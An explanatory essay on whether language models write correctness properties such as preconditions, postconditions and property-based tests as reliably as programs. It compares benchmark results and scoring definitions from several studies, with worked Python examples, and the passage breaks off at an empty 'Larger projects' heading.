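# Can language models write correctness properties as reliably as they write programs?

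## What a correctness property is and how one is scored

A correctness property is a statement about a program's behaviour that a computer can check and that should hold for every valid input. For example, a program that sorts a list should return a list of the same length. Programmers use properties to test software, or prove it correct, without first working out the right output for each input.

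Given a task in ordinary English, a large language model can write a program that performs it or a correctness property, which is a check that any correct program for the task must pass. Such checks are attractive because generated code usually comes with little evidence that it matches the request. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, point out that people who generate code from English have no good way to make sure the two agree. A wrong check is of little help, however, and published studies differ on whether models get checks right more or less often than programs, partly because research groups used different definitions of a correct check.

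### One task, several properties

Take the task "return the largest element of a non-empty list". A Python program for it could look like this:

```python
def find_max(a):
    best = a[0]
    for x in a[1:]:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

The word "non-empty" limits the inputs, and a precondition expresses that limit: it is a true-or-false check saying which inputs the program is required to handle. "Largest element" concerns the output, which is the business of a postcondition, a true-or-false check relating an input to the output the program returned for it. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, use the same task as their example. They trace the pairing to work by Hoare in 1969, which Meyer later brought into software development under the name "contract". Neither check needs a special notation, since ordinary Python functions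 will do:

```python
def pre(a):
    return len(a) > 0

def post_partial(result, a):
    return result in a

def post_full(result, a):
    return result in a and all(x <= result for x in a)

def post_strict(result, a):
    return post_full(result, a) and result >= 0
```

`post_full` is a full property: it accepts all correct outputs and rejects all wrong ones. `post_partial` only checks that the result comes from the list, which makes it a partial property, one that accepts all correct outputs and some wrong ones. `post_strict` adds a condition that the task never contained, perhaps because its writer was thinking of prices or ages. Running the three postconditions on concrete pairs of input and output shows the difference:

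| Input | Output | Correct? | `post_partial` | `post_full` | `post_strict` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 2, 10] | 10 | yes | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| [-5, -2, -10] | -2 | yes | accepts | accepts | rejects (false alarm) |
| [5, 2, 10] | 2 | no | accepts (missed bug) | rejects | rejects |

A property is too strict if it rejects some correct behaviour and too weak if it accepts some wrong behaviour. A programmer who relies on a property that is too strict will eventually look for a bug that does not exist. A property can usually be too weak in more than one way. For example, a postcondition that checks that the result is at least as large as every element, but not that it comes from the list, would accept 20 as the maximum of [5, 2, 10]. A property can also be both too strict and too weak. The check `result in a and result >= 0` raises the false alarm in the table and also misses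 the bug.

For preconditions, the practical consequences are reversed. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that removes the element at position k from an array. Positions start at zero, so the right precondition is that k is smaller than the array's size. If a model writes "smaller than the size minus one", the precondition is too strict. It excludes the last valid position, so testing will miss any bug that appears only there. If the model writes "smaller than the size plus one", the precondition is too weak. It allows a position past the end, which causes a false alarm when the program fails on an input it never had to handle.

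Properties can also describe a program while it is running. An invariant is a property that stays true throughout, such as a rule that holds for a data structure after every operation. One loop invariant in `find_max` is that `best` is never smaller than any element the loop has already passed. Proof tools generally need someone to write invariants explicitly. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,006 programming-contest problems with machine-checked solutions in *VeriContest*, and the median solution needed 12 loop invariants.

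### Property-based testing

A postcondition finds nothing until it has inputs and outputs to judge. An input generator is a program that produces test inputs, which ought to be valid and varied enough to reveal bugs. Here is one for the running example, followed by a loop that puts it to use:

```python
import random

def generate():
    size = random.randint(1, 10)
    return [random.randint(-20, 20) for _ in range(size)]

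for _ in range(100):
    a = generate()
    assert post_full(find_max(a), a)
```

The loop is a property-based test, which draws many inputs from a generator and checks a property on each. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the method with a small tool for the programming language Haskell. The tool ran each property on 100 random inputs by default and printed a counterexample if it found one. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately misstated a law about reversing two joined lists, one test refuted it, with the lists [2] and [-2, 1]. *Hypothesis 1.0 is out* (MacIver, 2015) describes Hypothesis, the Python counterpart, as based on QuickCheck. Hypothesis also shrinks a failing input to a minimal one before showing it to the programmer.

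The generator matters as much as the property. Suppose a programmer starts `find_max` with `best = 0` instead of `best = a[0]`. The program is then wrong only for lists whose numbers are all negative. The generator above produces such a list about one time in ten, so a hundred draws will almost certainly expose the bug. If the generator drew only numbers from 0 to 20, it would never expose the bug.

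Claessen and Hughes found a less obvious case of the same problem when they tested a function that inserts an element into a sorted list. They generated random lists and threw away the unsorted ones. Short lists are far more likely to be sorted by chance, so in one run 49 of the 100 remaining tests used an empty list and only 19 used a list with more than one element. The property passed, but this was rather weak evidence. They fixed the problem by writing a generator that builds sorted lists directly.

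### Scoring a program

Researchers usually score a generated program by running it on tests that the model has not seen. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) established this practice in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* with HumanEval, a collection of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for its problem.

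The usual summary figure is pass@1, the share of tasks a model gets right with a single attempt. It is a special case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n programs per problem, counted the c programs that passed, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random pick of k programs contains no correct one. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, so a model that solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts scores 0.6 on it.

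How demanding a pass@1 figure is depends on how thorough the tests are. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes an extension of HumanEval with 80 times as many tests, which lowered the tested models' pass@1 by up to 19.3%. Some programs that had passed the original tests were wrong on inputs those tests didn't cover. Later benchmarks use more tests, and VeriContest averages about 246 per problem.

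Tests with one fixed expected output can also mark a correct answer wrong when a task has several correct answers. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), the VeriContest repository has another 61 problems that the benchmark's evaluation excludes because their outputs need a problem-specific judge.

### Scoring a property

A property returns only true or false, so a scorer has to decide which outputs the property should accept. Scorers most often compare it with a reference property on a set of correct and incorrect outputs. Prasetya and colleagues did this for 40 tasks, accepting a model's postcondition only if it returned the same result as their own on every test pair of input and output. They got the correct outputs by running a correct program. They wrote some of the incorrect pairs by hand and got the rest by making small changes to the program and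 recording what the changed versions returned.

As with programs, testing too little overstates the model's accuracy. Of the postconditions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the hand-written tests, 9.6% failed when the automatically generated tests were added, even though the hand-written tests already exercised every branch of the programs.

Reference postconditions can be wrong too. Xie and colleagues tested their own, which human reviewers had already examined, against deliberately wrong outputs and found that 60 accepted some of these outputs. One was for a problem that asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or -1 for both if the number is absent. It accepted -9 and -8 as the positions. The team repaired all 60 before scoring any model, but the errors suggest that people, too, find it hard to tell a full postcondition from a partial one by reading it.

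Proof avoids the dependence on test data. Two properties can look quite different and mean the same: `result == sorted(a)[-1]` is equivalent to `post_full` on every non-empty list of integers. To establish this for a precondition P, a reference postcondition Q and a model's postcondition Q′, one proves two implications for every input a and every output r:

- P(a) and Q′(a, r) together imply Q(a, r), so the model's version is not too weak.
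- P(a) and Q(a, r) together imply Q′(a, r), so it is not too strict.

This is feasible mainly in a verification language such as Verus, Dafny or Lean, where one can write a specification and prove that a program meets it. Even there, researchers rarely rely on proof alone. Xie and colleagues used machine-checked proofs for preconditions, which tend to be short, but judged that current models could not reliably prove postconditions equivalent, so they tested those on correct and incorrect outputs instead. Ye and colleagues attempted a proof first and used tests when the prover could not reach a result. If a property passed the tests but had not been proved equivalent, they reported that equivalence "might hold".

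A property can also be scored by how many bugs it catches, which requires a correct program and some faulty ones but no reference property. Endres and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write many programs for each task, kept the distinct wrong ones (a median of 55 per task), and measured the share that a postcondition rejected on at least one input. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues instead altered the outputs of library functions, for instance by reversing the list of running totals that one function returns.

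For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. A model's test earns credit for a bug only if it fails while the bug is present and passes after the researchers remove it. Without the second condition, a test so strict that it always fails would earn credit for every bug.

The vocabulary for all this is unfortunately a mess. Many studies use "sound" and "complete", borrowed from logic, but attach them to opposite faults. Xie and colleagues call a postcondition sound if every correct program satisfies it. For Ye and colleagues it is sound if *only* correct programs satisfy it. Both groups then swap the two labels when they turn to preconditions. "Too strict" and "too weak" are the words used here, whatever a study's own label:

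| Study and kind of property | Its label for too strict | Its label for too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, postconditions | unsound | incomplete |
| Xie and colleagues, preconditions | incomplete | unsound |
| Ye and colleagues, postconditions | incomplete | unsound |
| Ye and colleagues, preconditions | unsound | incomplete |
| Prasetya and colleagues, both kinds | false negative | false positive |

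### Three readings of "as reliably"

One way to judge whether models write properties as reliably as programs is to compare their pass@1 on programs with the share of tasks for which they write a fully correct property, neither too strict nor too weak. This most closely matches how researchers score programs, since a property fails if it gives a single wrong verdict, as a program does if it gives a single wrong output.

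A more lenient measure counts only how many properties never reject correct code. This measure is sensible for a tool that interrupts programmers with warnings, but a model can score perfectly by writing the postcondition `return True` for every task, even though that postcondition never catches a bug.

Another measure is the share of bugs that the properties catch. It counts bugs rather than tasks, so it can differ widely from the share of properties that are fully correct. Suppose a model writes a property for each of five tasks, each task has five planted bugs, and every property misses exactly one bug. The model has caught 80% of the bugs but written no fully correct properties. The measure also depends on which bugs the researchers chose.

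The choice of interpretation can reverse a result. Endres and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a postcondition covering the whole task and, in a separate request, for a simpler one covering some aspect of it. Neither request included a reference program.

| Measure | Whole task | Some aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Postconditions that never rejected the correct program's output | 63% | 77% |
| Postconditions that caught every wrong program | 35% | 9% |
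| Average share of wrong programs caught, among postconditions that passed the first measure | 85% | 52% |

When asked for less, GPT-4 did better under the lenient reading and much worse under the other two. Metrics with the same name can use different readings. Endres and colleagues call their 63% and 77% "accept@1", by analogy with pass@1. Prasetya and colleagues also report an accept@1, but theirs requires a postcondition to reject the wrong outputs in the test suite as well as accept the correct ones. Comparing the accept@1 of Endres and colleagues with a pass@1 for programs would hold the program to a full standard but accept a partial property.

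## Arguments about which task should be easier

There are reasonable arguments both for expecting correctness properties to be easier to write than programs and for expecting them to be harder. Most of these arguments hold for only some kinds of task.

### Why checking might be easier

HumanEval includes the task of splitting an integer of at least 2 into its prime factors, in non-decreasing order, with each factor repeated as often as it divides the number. For 12 the answer is [2, 2, 3]. Here are a program and a full postcondition:

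```python
from math import prod

def factorize(n):
    factors = []
    d = 2
    while n > 1:
        while n % d == 0:
            factors.append(d)
            n //= d
        d += 1
    return factors

def is_prime(p):
    return p > 1 and all(p % d != 0 for d in range(2, p))

def post_factors(result, n):
    return (prod(result) == n
            and all(is_prime(p) for p in result)
            and result == sorted(result))
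```

The program and the postcondition are about equally long, but the program relies on an idea that the task doesn't state. It doesn't have to test whether `d` is prime, because by the time it reaches 4 or 6 it has already divided out every 2 and 3. Each line of the postcondition just restates a phrase of the task. The postcondition is full because every integer has only one factorization into primes.

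*Use Property-Based Testing to Bridge LLM Code Generation and Validation* (He, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses prime factorization to argue for properties. It compares them mainly with ordinary tests, which require a model to predict the right output. A model that wrongly believes each factor appears only once may write a program that returns [2, 3] for 12, and then a test that expects [2, 3]. Multiplying the factors exposes the mistake, since 2 × 3 is not 12. However, the paper's example check, which is labeled partial, covers only the product and the order, so it accepts [12] and [3, 4] as factorizations of 12. It omits the condition that the factors are prime, which takes the most code in `post_factors`.

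Their other example is graph colouring, where the task is to colour the nodes of a network so that no two connected nodes share a colour, using as few colours as possible. Finding such a colouring is very hard for large networks. Checking that connected nodes have different colours is easy, but that check also accepts a colouring that gives every node its own colour. A full property must also require that no valid colouring uses fewer colours, and nobody knows a fast general method for checking this.

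A slow method is to try every colouring with one colour fewer. It takes only a few lines and finishes quickly on small networks, which may be all that a tester needs. This is an advantage for properties, because a check can often use the most naive method available, while a contest program has to meet a time limit. When Xie and colleagues supplied a formal specification along with the English description, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote programs that ran out of time on 42 of 1,006 problems. They suggest that models copied the specification's "for all" conditions straight into the code instead of looking for an efficient algorithm.

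In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gave the name "asymmetry of verification" to the idea that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A Sudoku, for example, takes much longer to fill in than to check. Wei also lists exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and some data-processing programs are about as hard to check as to write. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

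The asymmetry, though, concerns checking a finished answer, and someone who writes a property has to create a check in advance that works for all inputs. Wei treats this work as preparation, after which a coding problem is quick to verify if the test cases have ample coverage. That doesn't establish how hard the preparation is. For Sudoku it is easy, because the rules of the puzzle are already conditions on the answer.

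If checking takes less skill than programming, a weaker model should be able to check a stronger one. He and colleagues tested this on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. DeepSeek-R1-32B solved 64.4% of the problems unaided. It solved 76.5% when it also wrote properties and test inputs to guide its own repairs, and 74.9% when Qwen2.5-Coder, which solved only 31.8% unaided, wrote them instead. He and colleagues conclude that validating properties is simpler than writing code. The results support this less strongly than they appear to, because the repairs also drew on each problem's public tests, and Self-Edit, an existing repair method that does not use properties, reached 73.6%.

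### Why checking might be harder

Many task descriptions explain what a program does instead of listing conditions. Prasetya and colleagues give the example of a program that "takes a list with no duplicates, and returns an increasingly sorted copy". To write the precondition and postcondition, a model has to infer that "no duplicates" limits the input, and that "sorted copy" means the output is in order and contains the same elements. Skill at programming might therefore not carry over to writing properties. To address this, they prompt the model to state the postcondition in English before coding it.

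People also make mistakes when writing correctness properties. The essay *The Specification Spectrum* recommends property-based testing and illustrates it with a test for a sorting function. The test checks only that no element of the output is larger than the next one, so a function that returns an empty list for every input would pass.

Sometimes a task's description is a procedure, and there may be no way to recognise the right output without carrying out that procedure. One task from Prasetya and colleagues encodes a string by shifting each letter a given number of places through the alphabet, wrapping round at the end and preserving case. Any full postcondition has to contain the shift, or its reverse, so it is roughly as complex as the program. Of their 40 full postconditions, 17 needed an explicit loop or recursion, and another 11 needed one "for all" or "there exists" inside another.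 Preconditions were usually simpler, but one required the input to be a string of properly nested brackets, and checking that took several functions, one of them recursive.

*The Specification Spectrum* makes the more sweeping claim that complete specifications of messy real-world applications are often longer than the software itself, which it calls "specification inversion". Gabriella Gonzalez makes a related argument in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), using the example of Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing coding agents. OpenAI published Symphony with a specification that other people's agents could use to rebuild it. The specification contains database fields, formulas and pseudocode. When Gonzalez had Claude Code build Symphony in Haskell from the specification, the result had several bugs. Even after fixes, the program made no progress on a request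 to create an empty repository.

This is one attempt with one document, and the document was only a sixth as long as OpenAI's implementation. It was also written to generate an application, and such a specification has to settle almost everything about the application, whereas a postcondition for a sorting function can leave the choice of algorithm open. The claim about length doesn't hold up for small, self-contained functions. Full specifications of contest problems are substantial, but apparently a little shorter than the solutions. The median specification in VeriContest has 26 lines, against 33 for the code, although Xie and colleagues left out problems whose solutions they could not verify in the time they allowed.

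### Turning a program into a postcondition

For many tasks there is a shortcut that makes both arguments less important. A model that can write the program can reuse it as a check:

```python
def post_from_program(result, a):
    return result == find_max(a)
```

Suppose that every valid input x has exactly one right output, f(x), and that the model's program returns g(x). The check accepts an output r exactly when r = g(x). A full postcondition accepts r exactly when r = f(x). So there are two cases for each input:

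- If g(x) = f(x), the check gives the right verdict on every possible output.
- If g(x) ≠ f(x), the check rejects the right output and accepts a wrong one, so it is both too strict and too weak.

The check is therefore a full postcondition if and only if the program is correct. The two will pass or fail together when scored on the same inputs, as long as the scorer includes the right output for each input. So a model's accuracy on full postconditions never has to be lower than its accuracy on programs, if the model may write ordinary code and each input has only one right output. Benchmark problems commonly have only one right output per input. When Xie and colleagues selected a smaller version of VeriContest, they removed problems that needed a special output checker, along with some others, and 914 of the 1,006 problems were left.

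If a model still does worse on full postconditions than on programs, there are several possible causes other than checking being inherently harder, which is probably not the reason.

Specifications may be harder to write than programs because of the language they use. A Verus postcondition cannot call ordinary executable code, so a model would have to restate its program as a mathematical definition, in a notation that is much rarer in its training data. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 got wrong in VeriContest, 72.3% failed because of syntax errors, before anyone could test what they meant.

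The instructions also matter. Endres and colleagues told models to write exactly one assert statement. Prasetya and colleagues object that this may limit models, since even human programmers cannot always fit a full postcondition into a single assertion. A program with a `while` loop doesn't fit. Their own prompt asks for a function and permits helper functions inside it, so a model could include a whole solution. It may still not do so, or may interpret the request as asking for conditions instead.

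Scoring rules can also lower the results for properties. Xie and colleagues count a specification as correct only if its precondition is also right. The shortcut doesn't help with preconditions, because a program can be correct on all valid inputs without containing any information about which inputs are valid.

The shortcut has a serious drawback because the check is no longer independent of the program. If `find_max` has a bug, comparing `find_max` with itself will never reveal it. The check is more useful against a program that somebody else wrote, but it will still miss any mistake that both programs make. `post_factors` is better in this respect, because a programmer who forgets about repeated factors could still write that the factors multiply to N, which would expose the error. Two postconditions can therefore be equally accurate but differ greatly in how useful they are.

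The shortcut of comparing an output with the program's own answer also fails when a task has several right answers. If the task is to return the elements that [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] have in common, in any order, both [2, 3] and [3, 2] are right. A program only has to find one of them, but a full postcondition has to accept both, and the shortcut would reject one. The property therefore takes more work to write than the program, although the extra work may be small, such as sorting both answers before comparing them. For graph colouring, a postcondition can combine a direct check that neighbours differ with a check that the number of colours equals the number in one's own solution. This postcondition is full if one's own solution uses the fewest colours possible.

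### What a property can tell the user

Some arguments for using correctness properties do not assume that they are easy to write. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that the main obstacle to reliable generated code is the gap between what users mean and what programs do. He proposes having AI translate informal requests into specifications that a computer can check.

His example is the request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. According to Lahiri, a typical model would write a program for the first meaning without mentioning the second. A user who wanted the second could find out from a postcondition such as this:

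```python
def post_unique(result, numbers):
    return (all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)
            and all(x in result for x in numbers
                    if numbers.count(x) == 1))
```

A postcondition that only compared the result with the model's own program would not help this user, however accurate it was. But Lahiri's conditions in `post_unique` are only partial. They accept [1, 1, 3, 4] because they don't forbid repeated numbers in the output.

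Lahiri describes a similar oversight in a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two arrays. The specification required every element of the result to be in both arrays and ruled out repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it even when the arrays share elements. An automated comparison with altered outputs found the flaw.

Only the user can settle what a request meant, so Lahiri wants tools to use the user's attention carefully. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. Each question covers a single example, the least demanding kind of specification that Lahiri considers. The study is good evidence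 that a partial specification can help if it addresses the right ambiguity, but it provides little evidence about whether models can write full ones.

### How many alarms are real

Whether a property is accurate enough to be useful also depends on the programs it checks. Suppose a check catches 80% of wrong programs and also rejects 10% of correct ones. If w is the share of programs that are wrong, the share of alarms that point to a real bug is:

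real share = 0.8w / (0.8w + 0.1(1 − w))

For 10,000 programs, this gives:

| Wrong programs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 500 (5%) | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 250 (2.5%) | 200 | 975 | 17% |

The check is equally accurate in all three rows. With a poor programmer, nearly every alarm is worth investigating, but with a very good one, about five in six are not. The last row is realistic for contest problems, since GPT-5.5 got about 2.5% of its VeriContest programs wrong. Properties therefore have to be more accurate to remain useful as programmers improve.

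Catching more bugs would hardly help, because even if the check caught every wrong program in the last row, only 20% of its alarms would be real. To bring that share back to 89% while still catching 80% of wrong programs, the check could reject only about 0.26% of correct programs, instead of 10%. This is why He and colleagues sensibly discard any check that rejects an output already known to be right, although a few public examples won't reveal every check that is too strict.

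How much harm a false alarm does depends on who has to deal with it. Prasetya and colleagues point out that a developer who traces a false alarm to a faulty property can repair the property, and the alarm won't come back. They consider missed bugs more dangerous. Their argument is strong for a property that checks the same function for years, but weaker if a model writes a new property for every new program. False alarms also do little harm if a tool discards rejected programs and generates replacements. In the last row of the table, 0.6% of the programs that pass the check are wrong, compared with 2.5% before the check.

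Better models will presumably write better properties as well, but this may not be enough to make most alarms real. Suppose a model checks each program by comparing it with a second program of its own, that each of the two is wrong on a share w of tasks, that their mistakes are independent, and that they never produce the same wrong output. An alarm then means that at least one of them is wrong, and the share of alarms in which the program under test is at fault is:

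real share = w / (w + (1 − w)w) = 1 / (2 − w)

At w = 50% this is 67%, and at w = 2.5% it is 51%. As the model improves, alarms become rarer, but about half of them are still false. For most alarms to be real, the property has to be more reliable than the program it checks.

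## Comparisons using checks written in Python

He and colleagues argued that properties are easier to write than programs, and they measured a large difference. Their figures come from work on Property-Generated Solver, a system that uses properties to repair programs. They described it in June 2025 and revised the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the title *PGS*. Another team has since compared programs and checks, both written in Python, and found programs much easier to write.

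### How Property-Generated Solver works

The system divides the work between a Generator, which writes and repairs the program, and a Tester, which writes the properties. The same model can play both roles. Each contest problem comes with a few public examples, which are inputs with their right outputs. The steps are:

1. The Generator writes a program from the problem description.
2. The Tester states up to five properties in words and turns them into checking code.
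3. The Tester discards any check that rejects the right output of a public example. Ideally, a check should also reject a wrong output from an earlier version of the program.
4. The Tester writes a script that produces 20 more inputs.
5. The Generator builds the checks into the program as assertions, so that a violation stops the program with an error, and runs it on all the inputs.
6. If something fails, the Tester reports one failing input, the program's output and the violated property. The Generator then repairs the program. The cycle repeats up to five times.

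In step 6 the Tester reports the shortest failing input. With DeepSeek-R1-32B on the 880 problems of LiveCodeBench, this gave a final score of 74.5%, compared with 71.5% when it reported the longest. He et al. suggest that models, like people, find a fault more easily in a small example.

The whole system therefore gained about 10 percentage points over the model's unaided 64.4%. (The 2026 version gives the final score as 76.5% in its main results and 74.5% in one other place.) Properties account for less than half of this gain. When measured separately in the 2026 version, properties added 1.3 points and the filter in step 3 added 3.1. Unfiltered properties apparently helped little, presumably because a check that is too strict leads the model to change a program that was already correct.

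The final results may still contain some false alarms. Wrong answers fell from 25.3% to 10.5% of problems, but runtime errors, which include property violations, rose from 4.6% to 11.8%. He and colleagues interpret the increase as hidden mistakes being detected, but they don't separate these from errors caused by overly strict checks, which would also raise the rate.

### Two comparisons that favour checks

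He and colleagues compared how often a model wrote a correct program with how often it wrote an accurate check:

| Version and problems | Model | Correct programs | Accurate checks | Accurate checks after the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, easy | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 62.4% | 82.4% | – |
| 2025, medium | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 17.5% | 62.8% | – |
| 2025, hard | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 1.1% | 48.9% | – |
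| 2026, all 100 problems | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 63.0% | 87.0% | 93.0% |
| 2026, the 34 hard ones | DeepSeek-R1-32B | 32.4% | 76.5% | 88.2% |

The 2025 table does not include the model's name, but its program scores are identical to those of DeepSeek-Coder-V2 elsewhere in the paper. Both models are now old, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved only 26.7% of these problems overall.

In both versions, the checks' lead over the programs is much larger on hard problems. The 2026 sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the lead. Of the 34 hard problems, the model wrote correct programs for 11 and accurate checks for 26. For at least 24 of all 100 problems, it must have written an accurate check but an incorrect program. The filter's benefit on hard problems is less certain because it amounts to four additional accurate checks.

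The filtered figure is also not quite comparable with the program score, because the filter uses known correct outputs to remove bad checks. One could screen programs similarly by generating several and discarding those that fail a public example. The fairer comparison is therefore 87.0% against 63.0%, which is still a wide gap.

### What counted as an accurate check

The main problem with these results is that neither version properly explains how the team decided whether a check was accurate. The 2025 version describes the measure only as the model's accuracy in formulating properties "intended to check correctness". The 2026 version defines "verification accuracy" only in a table caption, which doesn't specify which wrong solutions or inputs the team used. If those wrong solutions were easy to catch, a partial property could count as accurate.

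The choice of tests can greatly change a model's score. On hard problems, 18.1% of DeepSeek-Coder-V2's programs passed the public examples, but only 1.1% passed the hidden tests. If He and colleagues had used the public examples alone, the model's pass rate on these problems would have been about 16 times as high.

The prompts suggest that many of the checks were partial. The 2026 version asks the model for a function that tests "a specific property or invariant", which is much less than a complete specification. One of its two examples compares the output with a sorted copy of the input, which is a complete property for sorting. The other is the partial check for prime factorization that tests only the product. He and colleagues acknowledge that it is often hard to tell in advance whether a generated property is complete or partial.

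Two worked cases in the 2026 version show how much the checks vary. In one problem, each move inverts a stretch of a binary string, starting from either end, at a cost equal to the length of the stretch. The task is to find the lowest total cost of making all the characters equal. The model had written a faulty program, and it added five assertions. Three concern the answer:

- It must not be negative.
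- It must be 0 if the characters are already equal.
- It must be positive otherwise.

The three assertions rule out very few wrong answers. For the string 010, the right answer is 2, but the faulty program returns a larger number, which passes all three.

The other two assertions require two of the program's internal variables to be finite. One of them failed on the string 0011, although the program correctly returns 2 for that string. The failure was a false alarm for that input, but the program did have a bug, and the model then wrote a correct program. The assertion still wasn't a correctness property, because the correct program doesn't contain those variables.

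The other case better supports He and colleagues' view. Players pass a ball a given number of times, and the program must find the starting player who gives the largest total of player numbers. The model's program used a complicated method to skip repeated cycles of passes. For up to 100 passes, the model's check replayed them one by one and compared the totals. This exposed the bug on an input with only three players and four passes. A model could well write this slow check correctly after failing to write a fast program.

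The 2025 prompt template showed the Tester the candidate program, even though the paper recommends properties because they are independent of the program's mistakes. This probably put the checks at a disadvantage. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) describes a coin game in which Alice moves first and should win, but a faulty program names Bob. A model that saw the program accepted the answer, but it found the mistake when it saw only the task, the input and the output. Across two datasets, hiding the code improved the correlation between the models' verdicts and the truth by up to 39%. The 2026 version of Property-Generated Solver gives the Tester a correct input-output example instead of the candidate program.

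### The same comparison with full specifications

*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models on writing both programs and specifications for 2,347 problems from the programming site LeetCode. Each specification consisted of a precondition and a postcondition, both written as ordinary Python functions. The team removed 147 problems that seemed to have several right answers.

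To pass, a specification had to give the right verdict on every test, about 215 per problem on average. The tests included up to 50 valid inputs with their right outputs, up to 50 invalid inputs, and an average of 67 wrong outputs, which the team collected from faulty model-written programs. A program had to pass every valid test. The team also calculated a more forgiving score. For programs, this was the average share of tests passed. For specifications, it combined the share of valid tests accepted, a, with the share of invalid tests rejected, b:

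score = 2ab / (a + b)

| Model | Programs, strict | Specifications, strict | Programs, forgiving | Specifications, forgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% | 41.8% | 95.4% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 | 88.2% | 41.6% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.8% | 18.0% | 83.8% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.4% | 13.9% | 79.7% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6% | 6.0% | 74.7% | 51.1% |

Programs scored higher than checks in every row, so writing the checks in Python is not enough to make them easier. Weak programming doesn't explain He and colleagues' result either. Qwen3-8B wrote correct programs for 60.6% of these problems, close to the 63.0% of DeepSeek-R1-32B in the 2026 comparison, but wrote fully correct specifications for only 6.0%. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different problems. Their results most likely conflict because they required different things of a check.

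For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap between programs and specifications is almost 50 points under the strict rule and 4 under the forgiving one. The table implies that its failing specifications scored about 85% on average, while its failing programs passed about 47% of their tests. A typical faulty specification is right in almost every case, but a wrong program tends to be wrong on many inputs.

Most of the errors made the specifications too weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5's specifications accepted every valid test for 84.8% of problems but rejected every invalid test for only 47.5%. Filtering against public examples would not have helped much. Even if a filter had fixed every specification that rejected valid tests, without letting any more invalid tests through, the strict score would have risen only from 41.8% to 47.5%.

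#### The contribution of preconditions

The strict rule also requires the precondition to reject every invalid input, and the scoring of programs has no equivalent requirement. Many invalid inputs were fairly trivial. Of those the team classified, 39.2% had the wrong type or format and 41.0% contained a value outside the allowed range.

Other errors were difficult to detect. One problem gives two equally long arrays and asks for the fewest swaps between matching positions that make both strictly increasing, with a guarantee that this is possible. GPT-5-mini's postcondition was correct in every test and rejected all 23 wrong outputs. However, the specification as a whole failed because its precondition accepted the arrays [1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6] and [6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1], for which the task is impossible. Each matching pair adds up to 7, and swapping the two numbers doesn't change that, but if both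 arrays were increasing, the sums would have to increase too.

Preconditions probably explain only part of the gap. GPT-5-mini's complete specifications passed on 47.0% of the original 2,494 problems. Chen, Dai and colleagues also report pass rates for its postconditions alone in 61 overlapping problem categories, and 50 of these rates were between 55% and 67%. They give no matching program score for GPT-5-mini, but all of these rates are well below GPT-5's 88.2% for programs.

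The prompts may have widened the gap too. The prompt template for programs included starter code, but the one for specifications contained only the problem description, so models had to guess some details of the interface. Among GPT-5-mini's failed tests, 16.2% failed because a function had the wrong signature, for example by accepting two arguments when it received four. One postcondition for a tree problem was written for a tree stored as a list, so it rejected the right answer, which was an object. Mismatches like this one may partly explain the low scores on tree problems, which Chen, Dai and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of reasoning about recursive structures.

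#### Right programs with wrong checks

In one of the team's examples, GPT-5 took the shortcut of reusing its program as a postcondition, but added an incorrect assertion. The task was to replace every period in an internet address with "[.]". GPT-5's program was a single call to Python's `replace`, and its postcondition made the same call and compared the results. The postcondition also asserted that the output contains no periods. Correct outputs contain periods inside the brackets, so the postcondition rejected all of them.

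In another problem, a player moves around a grid and must be on a target cell after exactly t steps. A player who starts on the target can't be back there after one step. GPT-5's program handled this special case, but the postcondition left it out and accepted a wrong answer.

In a third problem, the task is to find the shortest run of numbers that adds up to a target in an array that repeats forever. The program calculated how many complete repetitions it needed, but the postcondition searched only two copies of the array. For [1, 2, 3] and a target of 30, the right answer is 15 numbers. Two copies add up to only 12, so the postcondition accepted the answer that no such run exists.

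GPT-5 plainly knew how to solve all three problems, but it didn't reliably carry its solutions over to the postconditions.

#### Larger projects

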